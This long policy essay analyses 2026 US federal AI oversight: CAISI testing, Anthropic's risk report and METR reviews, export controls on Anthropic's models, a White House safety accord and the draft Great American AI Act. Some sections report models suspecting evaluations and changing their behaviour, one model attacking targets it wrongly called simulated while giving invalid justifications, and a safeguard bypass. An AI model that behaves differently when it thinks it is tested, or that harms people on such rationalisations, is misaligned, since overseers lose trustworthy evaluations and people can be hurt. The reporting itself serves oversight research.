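Access can provide internal documents as well as models to test, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much such documents can change an outsider's judgment. In the report, which covers the period to July 15, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low" (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

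In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of that section for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

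The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light and relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its feedback. A company with more to hide could have vetoed the review, and the public would not have learned that the monitoring looked weaker from inside.

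METR had more information for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. It had been more critical of the previous edition, from February 2026. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, also written with access to some private material, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

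Better access did not let the public check the reasoning. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its overall conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Government testers working with classified material might be able to share even less.

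Testing a model would not reveal some failures. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, those filters were off for 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. CAISI could have tested the model for months without discovering this, because the fault was in how the company operated its safeguards.

This limits what the states would gain from a deal that provided only model testing. The states' framework duties and the Illinois audit are better suited to finding this sort of failure, although that doesn't settle whether Anthropic's lapse broke any promise in its framework.

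### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators must also consider whether a model behaves normally during tests. In a British government test before release, a version of Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic tried to measure this for Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during the company's own behavioral tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice. For three earlier Claude models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much the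 suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

An outside evaluator with black-box access would have trouble producing even the 43% figure, because they could notice a model's suspicion of being tested only when the model wrote it down. Anthropic could look for signs of it inside the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

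What happened in AISI's hacking test was roughly the opposite of the natural fear that a model will behave better when it suspects a test, making its results look safer than they should. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

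Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation. A developer could be tempted to dismiss such results, but the recommendation seems right because the model in the original incident believed it was in a simulation and was wrong.

Tests of capability are less vulnerable to the problem than tests of behavior. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it has shown that it can, whether or not it recognizes the test. A failure is less informative, because the model might be performing below its ability. CAISI mostly tests capabilities, so its findings of danger are probably more reliable than its clean results.

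### CAISI and the White House

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director, and other staff have left. In April 2026, the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

CAISI's place in the government is also changing. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI, according to a senior Commerce official. In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official had told The Information about coordination problems. Reuters relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*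 (2026) but could not reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

In November, the Associated Press revealed that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the administration might politicize decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the tech industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such roles. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps a larger budget.

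The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. The statement did not address whether White House officials can change a test result or stop CAISI from reporting one.

There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. CAISI was also never strongly independent of the president, as its agreements with developers already follow the commerce secretary's directives. The change in reporting lines would worry people less if CAISI were still publishing its findings, because readers could compare them with the White House's account. Without them, readers would have no way of knowing if the administration had been lenient with a company it liked or unusually harsh with one it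 disliked.

This weakens CAISI's access as a substitute for state law. If Congress preempted state frontier laws in return for more testing by CAISI, the value of the deal would depend heavily on the administration in office. Congress could reduce that dependence by giving CAISI statutory powers or a duty to publish, and several bills propose something similar.

### After a bad result

Under the current agreements, as under OpenAI's 2025 offer, a developer can release a model that CAISI finds dangerous and decline to submit its next one. NIST's announcement mentions only voluntary improvements, and the June order doesn't require a developer to fix anything.

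Political pressure may limit that freedom. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the White House was in effect running a "soft compliance system", in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any power to license models, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Such pressure could get the government better access and quicker fixes than the written terms suggest, but it could also make companies wary of sharing bad news.

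## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models and the September accord

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and in September six companies promised President Trump that they would hire outside safety auditors. Congress had passed no law on frontier models before either event, and neither displaced any state law. The government still gained more influence over releases than OpenAI had offered it in 2025 in exchange for preemption.

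### How two models came off the market

The June dispute was about hacking. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner's article for the Center for American Progress, traces the dispute to April, when Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had advanced cybersecurity abilities. The announcement led to Trump's June 2 order on voluntary testing. By June 12, Anthropic had released two more models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

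Then another company, reportedly Amazon, told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the bypass reportedly let users do things the safeguards were supposed to block, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

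The two sides disagree about how serious this was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It added that the government had known about them before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

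The public evidence doesn't settle whether the export controls were justified. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which makes the controls look selective. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated them. But a dangerous weakness is still dangerous if a competitor's model shares it, and officials may have had evidence they could not publish.

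Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The company now needed a license to let any foreign national anywhere in the world use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

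The controls still allowed Americans to use the models. But Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationalities, so the only sure way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone, which it did within hours. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

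The withdrawal therefore depended on Anthropic not knowing its customers' nationalities. A developer that checked nationality at sign-up could have kept serving Americans, including any American criminals, so an export control is an unreliable way to keep a dangerous model off the market.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but the letter did not address exemptions for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls at the end of the month, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks, according to DW.

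OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. Before launching GPT-5.6, it showed the government what the models could do. On June 26, at the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release.

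OpenAI was under no order to wait, but its main competitor had lost two models in one evening two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could reasonably guess that refusing might bring similar action against it.

### Whether the Commerce Department had the authority

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security impose a license requirement on one company immediately, without public comment. Commerce had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is the bureau's regulations, which let it require a license when an item might be diverted to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

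Both grounds depend on counting a foreigner's use of a model as an export. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, text travels to and from Anthropic's servers, but the model's weights stay there. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. A bill that hasn't become law is fairly weak evidence of what an older statute means, but the bureau's own opinions are stronger evidence.

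It is also unclear what Commerce was controlling. The model weights would be the most natural target, since they are the actual technology, but a control on them would not affect ordinary customers. It would mostly shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw. The Biden administration issued a rule that put model weights on the export-control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it. Commerce therefore probably could not have relied on the list, according to a Harvard Law Review blog essay.

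The government could argue instead that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But the argument would justify blocking only instructions for an attack, and most of what people ask a model is harmless. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those instructions from harmless answers, a claim the company disputes.

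Another problem is that the rule on military-intelligence users applies to particular countries, while the letter required a license for every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown calls this requirement unprecedented, though the firm accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its fear. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by News Times, that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

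Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, but courts may never resolve these questions because Commerce withdrew the controls within three weeks. The head of the bureau told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Commerce can therefore threaten to do the same again, and the threat is useful to the government whether or not it is lawful. A company can't be sure of winning in court, and even one with a good case would have its model offline during the lawsuit, while competitors release new models every few weeks.

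### Licensing without a licensing law

The June order disclaims any power to license models, but Conner argues that the administration created a licensing system anyway, through steps that don't individually amount to licensing. The administration decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it.

Critics with quite different politics agree that the government is in effect licensing frontier models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the supposedly voluntary program a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after the release and followed no evident rule.

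The licensing description fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. In an ordinary licensing system, a developer applies before release, an agency judges the application against published criteria, and a rejected applicant can appeal. Anthropic had already released its models when the government imposed export controls on them. OpenAI waited for approval in practice, but nobody has published the criteria that GPT-5.6 had to meet. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the government's unpublished framework covers and who has access to it.

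Most of the public evidence also comes from June, before the framework was finished. Later releases may have gone through it without difficulty, or officials may have asked for delays that no one disclosed. "De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on companies that month, but it is harder to say whether it describes a routine practice.

The secrecy would matter less if everyone trusted the officials involved. Conner imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and giving it the best models before an election, while the Democrats wait. The administration could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner presents both as hypotheticals and gives no evidence that either has happened. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute also worried about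 companies out of political favor.

Still, speed was one clear advantage of the June action over state law. No state frontier law lets an official stop a release, and SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the bypass, because nobody had been hurt. If the danger was as grave as Sacks claimed, only the federal government could have acted in time. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants the president to have a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

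### The accord of September 29

The administration's next step was gentler. On September 29, after a lunch at the White House, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes three of the accord's four commitments. Each company would adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The fourth appears to be an internal team that monitors model safety, since the companies later accepted a deadline for one.

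Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. CAISI can test Microsoft's models under its May agreement, but Microsoft has not joined the promise to hire an auditor.

The commitments that Rugaber and colleagues report include nothing on state law. The companies apparently got no promise of preemption and didn't agree to stop asking for it. The accord could not have displaced state law in any case. But according to the accord, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in laws and regulations, and a bill that did so could easily include a preemption clause.

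The reported terms also do not expand the government's access to models. The auditor examines the company's controls, and the company's own board reads the result. Washington got a public promise. The president called the arrangement "morally binding" and, the same day, assured the companies that he would never stifle the technology.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The White House published a schedule that evening (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

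| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

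A company could meet all of these deadlines and change very little. It has to hire an auditor by December 31, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), the controls are supposed to monitor "critical areas" that nobody has fully defined. The board meeting is only an aim. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

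The Illinois audit is stricter, because a statute defines the auditor's task and enforces the duty with fines. But it isn't required until 2028, a year after the accord's auditors should be in place. If those auditors do serious work, auditors with some experience will be available when the Illinois requirement begins. Companies may cite the accord's audits as proof that a statutory audit is redundant if the work is superficial.

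Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had promised them before. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to rely so heavily on self-policing. Shri Narayanan, also at USC, thought the accord balanced regulation against the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation will need to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

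State law could provide a little of that enforcement. If a company wrote the accord's audit into the safety framework that SB 53 requires and then skipped the audit, California could seek a penalty. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these fit their duties under state law. A cautious company may leave the accord out of its framework. But a federal law that preempted SB 53 without replacing it would remove one of the few ways to enforce the accord's promises.

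### What access is worth now

One conclusion from 2026 is that the federal government no longer needs to offer preemption in exchange for access to models. In March 2025, OpenAI could suggest that companies might withhold access without relief from state laws. Since then, the government has signed testing agreements with five developers, secured a delay to a major release by asking for one, and obtained promises of audits from six companies, all without preempting any state laws.

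Relief from state law may also be worth less to the companies than it was. SB 53's duties are mostly paperwork, and its penalties are small. Because of the June letter, every customer lost access to Anthropic's two newest models for two weeks, and most lost it for nearly three. A developer that could be protected from state or federal action, but not both, would now probably choose protection from federal action.

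This is a good argument against OpenAI's original offer, but a weaker one against all trades involving preemption. The White House, which holds the access, needed no incentive to support preemption because it already wanted to override state AI laws and asked companies for almost nothing in return. Congress and the states were the ones who resisted.

Congress has gained much less than the White House. Its members can't read the framework, and CAISI no longer publishes its findings. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the 2025 white paper on the moratorium, organized a letter asking for the framework's release. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that policymakers need the framework while they work to write rules for frontier AI into law. Members who want to know what the tests found, or want testing to continue under the next president,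 still have something to gain from a deal on preemption.

The executive's gains are also fragile. A court could rule that remote use of a model is not an export, a new president could drop the program, and a company that learned its customers' nationality could avoid much of the threat. Officials also can't use the threat very often, because a long ban on a frontier model could, as Rozenshtein notes, reduce confidence in the whole American industry. A statutory testing duty would not have these weaknesses.

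### Why both sides now want a statute

The events of June gave companies a reason to want the law their critics were already asking for. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said that it did not want the government's control over early access to become permanent and that it was working with officials on a repeatable process. Anthropic already wanted the government to be able to block very dangerous models, but days before the letter arrived, Amodei had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Competition Policy International's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry were even yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation.

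Critics of the administration want much the same protections. Conner asks Congress for clear requirements, disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a power for Congress to override restrictions. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch models on and off. Tech Policy Press presents the Great American AI Act, which pairs federal audits with a freeze on state law, as an attempt to fill the accountability gap left by the June order.

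A shared wish for a statute makes a bargain possible again, but the bargain doesn't have to include preemption. The problem in June was federal discretion, which Congress can limit without changing any state law. It could offer developers published thresholds, a deadline for the government's decision and a quick appeal to a judge. In return, developers would submit their most capable models for testing. This trade would give companies something they now badly want at no loss to the states.

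Companies would probably ask for preemption as well, since any serious bill on frontier AI is an obvious place to put it. They may have to concede more for it than before. WilmerHale describes the November midterms as a Democratic wave and expects more congressional oversight of AI companies in 2027, and Democrats in Congress objected most to preemption without federal rules.

Trump would also have a reason to veto a statute of this kind, because it would take away discretion that the White House now has over the companies. Preemption is one of the few things Congress could offer him for giving that discretion up. The concession would then go to the White House, and the states would still be the ones to lose authority.

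## The Great American AI Act: federal audits in return for a three-year freeze on state law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, two days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. For three years, the bill would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire private auditors licensed by CAISI.

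Under this exchange, auditors would inspect the companies and report to CAISI, but the government would gain no new access to models. CAISI could still test a model only if the developer volunteered it.

The sponsors were seeking comments on the draft and had not yet formally introduced it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft later developed into the FRONTIER Act, which was welcomed by Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI. Unlike OpenAI's 2025 offer, the June draft put both halves of the trade into statutory language, so readers can check what each side would have received.

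### What developers would owe

The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 through 2029. The authorization would only permit this spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million, while the Associated Press reported $10 million. The act would also let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers, and pay technical experts more than the civil service scale allows.

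The publishing and reporting duties closely follow California's SB 53. Bullock found some of them copied almost verbatim, but several of the changes are important.

The draft counts more events as critical safety incidents than California's law does. Companies would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which California probably does not require. They would also have to report loss of control of a model, or a failure of its "risk-mitigation measures". The bypass that led the government to act against Anthropic's models that June would probably have qualified as such a failure. This category may be too wide, since Britain's AI Security Institute has found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Without a narrower rule from the Commerce Department, companies might have to report every successful jailbreak. The Future of Privacy Forum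 points out that the definition omits one item on California's list, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

Penalties would reach $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the state laws might still be harsher in some cases, because they don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day.

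Most importantly, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for companies' frameworks and reports, and write rules on how companies assess catastrophic risk. California has no power to do this, even when a framework is as thin as xAI's.

The draft is also weaker than state law in other ways. It exempts developers with $50 million or less in yearly revenue from even the basic reports. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The draft only tells CAISI to set up a channel for such reports and doesn't require anyone to use it. The draft also drops the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require.

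The act's whistleblower section covers more people than California's, including contractors, but protects them only when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal AI law. An engineer who warned officials about a dangerous but legal experiment would have no federal protection. Bullock calls this a serious defect because legal work on frontier models could plausibly put the public at risk.

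### Who would see models and records

Each large developer would have to retain a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The draft calls these auditors independent verification organizations. They would check whether the company had obeyed the law and followed its own framework, as in Illinois. They would also judge whether its safeguards were good enough, which the Illinois audit does not require.

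Under the draft, safeguards are good enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 1% chance of helping to kill 10,000 people, which is 100 expected deaths, and also expects it to save 1,000 lives by speeding up drug research. On a simple reading, the model passes. Many people would reject that trade-off, and there is no agreed method for estimating either number.

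| Who | What they would get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed auditors | Unredacted records, staff, systems and other information reasonably needed for the audit | Developers can impose narrowly tailored security and confidentiality rules |
| CAISI | Audit reports, with supporting materials on request; incident reports | No power to demand a model for testing |
| State attorneys general who opt in | Incident reports, audit reports and referrals from auditors | A federal lawsuit takes priority over theirs |
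| Maintainers of critical open-source software | Large developers' frontier models that have cybersecurity or software skills | For cybersecurity only; maintainers must be based in the United States |
| The public | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, and combined summaries of audit findings | Companies can redact; audit reports are exempt from records requests |

Auditors would probably have a stronger case under the Act for access to a model without its safeguards than they do in Illinois. The term "systems" can reasonably be read to include the model itself, and it is hard to judge safeguards without knowing what the model can do when they fail. CAISI could settle the question in its rules on minimum audit requirements.

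The public would learn less than under the Illinois law, which makes companies publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit. But any state attorney general could receive the audit reports and sue under federal law, even one whose state has never passed a frontier law. Trahan's office says this ensures that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure".

But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would block a state's suit or put it on hold. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient administration might therefore be able to end a strong state case by filing its own and settling it cheaply.

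CAISI's own testing would stay voluntary, under a separate program in which developers could submit their models for federal tests. The draft also bars every level of government from using information that companies share with CAISI to regulate the activity it concerns. This would encourage companies to be candid, but it would limit how officials could use what they learned. The same subsection lists receiving audit results among CAISI's duties, so a company might argue that officials can't act on those either. A court would probably disagree, because the audit section provides for enforcement, but the sponsors could easily have made this clear.

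The provision for open-source maintainers is the draft's most direct requirement to provide a model to outsiders. Maintainers look after free software that much of the internet relies on, often with few resources. A capable model could help them find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

### What happens after a bad audit

If an auditor gets past a new model's safeguards and obtains expert help with a biological weapon, what happens next depends mainly on what the company promised in its framework.

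If the company promised not to release a model like this until its safeguards worked, releasing it earlier would break federal law. The Justice Department or a participating state attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day and ask a court to order the company to comply. That is much stronger than California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation.

If the framework was vague, the auditor could still report that the safeguards were inadequate and recommend fixes. The company would have 30 days to send CAISI a summary of the findings and its planned response, along with the auditor's signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. Two weeks later, it would have to tell the auditor what steps, "if any", it had taken. Apparently, a company could report that it had done nothing and face no penalty.

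The draft punishes a company for not hiring an auditor or for withholding records, but it may not require the company to do anything meaningful about the findings, which Bullock identifies as a major gap. CAISI could order another audit, and might use its power to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Bullock doubts that CAISI could rely on that power, because courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into general language. The draft gives CAISI no express power to stop a release.

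The bill has a similar gap in emergencies. An auditor must tell CAISI within seven days if new information overturns an earlier favorable finding. The developer then has seven days to respond, but this duty is not among those that carry penalties. Auditors must also refer a case to prosecutors when a developer's failure to comply with the audit section poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so they might not have to refer a company that cooperated fully while running a dangerous model.

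The draft does more about lenient auditors. Companies would still choose their own auditors, but CAISI would have to revoke the license of any auditor that had verified models whose safeguards proved inadequate. This would counteract the pressure on auditors to please their clients, which Bullock expects to ruin the Illinois audits. In exchange, auditors would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because few firms would accept work that could bankrupt them after a single disaster, but this immunity would leave CAISI as almost the only check on auditors.

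### What states could no longer regulate

The preemption clause would bar any state or local law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does with a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as a developer of the new version.

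The clause covers any AI model, while the main federal duties apply only to frontier models. A hospital's system for spotting tumors would be outside the federal rules, but states could not specifically regulate its training.

Three exemptions limit the clause. States would keep generally applicable laws, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws, along with common-law claims such as injury suits. They could regulate what happens "upon or after" deployment, including how companies offer and use AI products. They would also keep the enforcement powers the draft gives them. The clause is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which would have covered nearly all state regulation of AI.

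The phrase "specifically regulating" is hard to interpret. It appears in no existing preemption statute, according to Bullock. Courts could read it in two ways.

On a facial reading, a court would preempt a state law only if its text regulated training, fine-tuning or pre-release decisions. On a functional reading, the court would look at what a company has to do to comply, so it would preempt a law about offering chatbots to children if a company could obey it only by training the model differently.

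Bullock expects courts to prefer something like the functional reading, and relies partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). The California pork law in that case, a different one from the law in *Ross*, banned slaughterhouses from butchering pigs that could not walk and from selling their meat. Federal law barred states from adding their own requirements for slaughterhouse operations, and California defended its sales ban as a rule about sales rather than operations. The Supreme Court held that the ban was preempted because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise a state could regulate slaughterhouses however it liked by banning the sale of meat produced in any other way.

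The comparison is limited, partly because the preemption clause in *Harris* was broader, as Bullock accepts. The word "specifically" must also have some effect, and the draft expressly protects laws on offering AI products. Its findings give the purpose as preempting state rules "specifically targeting" model development, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office uses the same words. "Targeting" suggests that a law's aim matters as well as its effects. A court might therefore strike down a sales rule that is an obvious attempt to regulate training, but uphold a chatbot law that affects training only incidentally.

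### The clause applied to four state laws

| State law | Facial reading | Functional reading | Matching federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework duties fall; some reporting duties might survive | Most or all of it falls | Yes, with gaps |
| California AB 2013 | Probably falls | Falls | None |
| Texas ban on developing certain abusive systems | Falls, at least for new or retrained models | Same | None |
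| Idaho chatbot law | Probably survives | Depends on whether companies can comply without retraining | None |

SB 53's framework duty would be preempted on either reading, because a framework mostly describes how a company assesses a model and decides whether to release it. According to its definitions on CounselStack, the law also applies only to those who have trained a frontier model or begun to train one. California could try to save the rest of the law by arguing that it concerns deployment, since the transparency report is due when a model is released and some incidents happen only after release.

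The sponsors intended federal law to replace these state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the draft would not override the state frontier laws. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as laws the draft would "federalize", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version.

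**AB 2013**, a California law, requires developers to post summaries of the data they used to train their models. A developer could easily argue that the Act preempts it, since it regulates developers and concerns what they did during training. California's best reply is that the law regulates only what companies publish and leaves them free to train however they like. Trahan's office and Bullock both expect the Act to preempt it.

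Trahan's office objects that AB 2013 has no size threshold, so it burdens start-ups and open-source developers as well as frontier companies. The draft would keep transparency reports for frontier developers only. But those reports wouldn't have to cover training data, so even the largest companies would no longer have to disclose information about it. An artist who wanted to know whether a company had trained on her work would lose a source of information, with no federal replacement.

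Texas forbids anyone to develop an AI system that poses as a child while describing sexual acts, or one intended to generate child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. Bullock thinks the Act would almost certainly preempt this ban because it explicitly covers development, though the Act's sponsors presumably did not intend to protect such systems.

In practice, Texas would mainly lose the power to act against someone who had trained such a model but not yet released it. The state could still punish anyone who distributed or used the system, and its general laws against child sexual abuse material would remain in force. It could also argue that someone who gives an existing model new instructions, without changing its weights, has developed a system but not a model. Members of Congress would still find this gap hard to defend, and one added exemption would fix it.

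Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act regulates the companies that operate chatbots, so on a facial reading it concerns deployment and survives preemption. Bullock is unsure whether it survives on a functional reading, because the only realistic way for operators to comply with such rules may be to change how they train or fine-tune a model.

Whether a state law is preempted could depend on engineering. Suppose a state requires operators to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm. If filtering the chatbot's answers works reliably, the operator can comply without changing the model, and the law looks safe from preemption. If only retraining works, the same law looks more like a command to developers. Courts would have to decide which is true, probably after hearing conflicting expert testimony, and the answer might change as filters improved.

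Opponents emphasize this problem. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that rules on addictive design, biased hiring systems or copying an artist's voice have to apply to the developer, because companies deploying someone else's model can't make the necessary changes without access to its weights or training data.

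ARI sometimes overstates this. It claims that adding safeguards to a finished product cannot fix discrimination, but an employer can stop using a biased hiring tool, and states could still require that. People could also still bring civil rights suits, and courts can order developers to hand over records as evidence. But ARI is right that many laws don't fall clearly on one side of the line. Bullock adds that Colorado's new AI law and some California privacy rules would almost certainly be preempted too.

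### Three years of preemption for two years of audits

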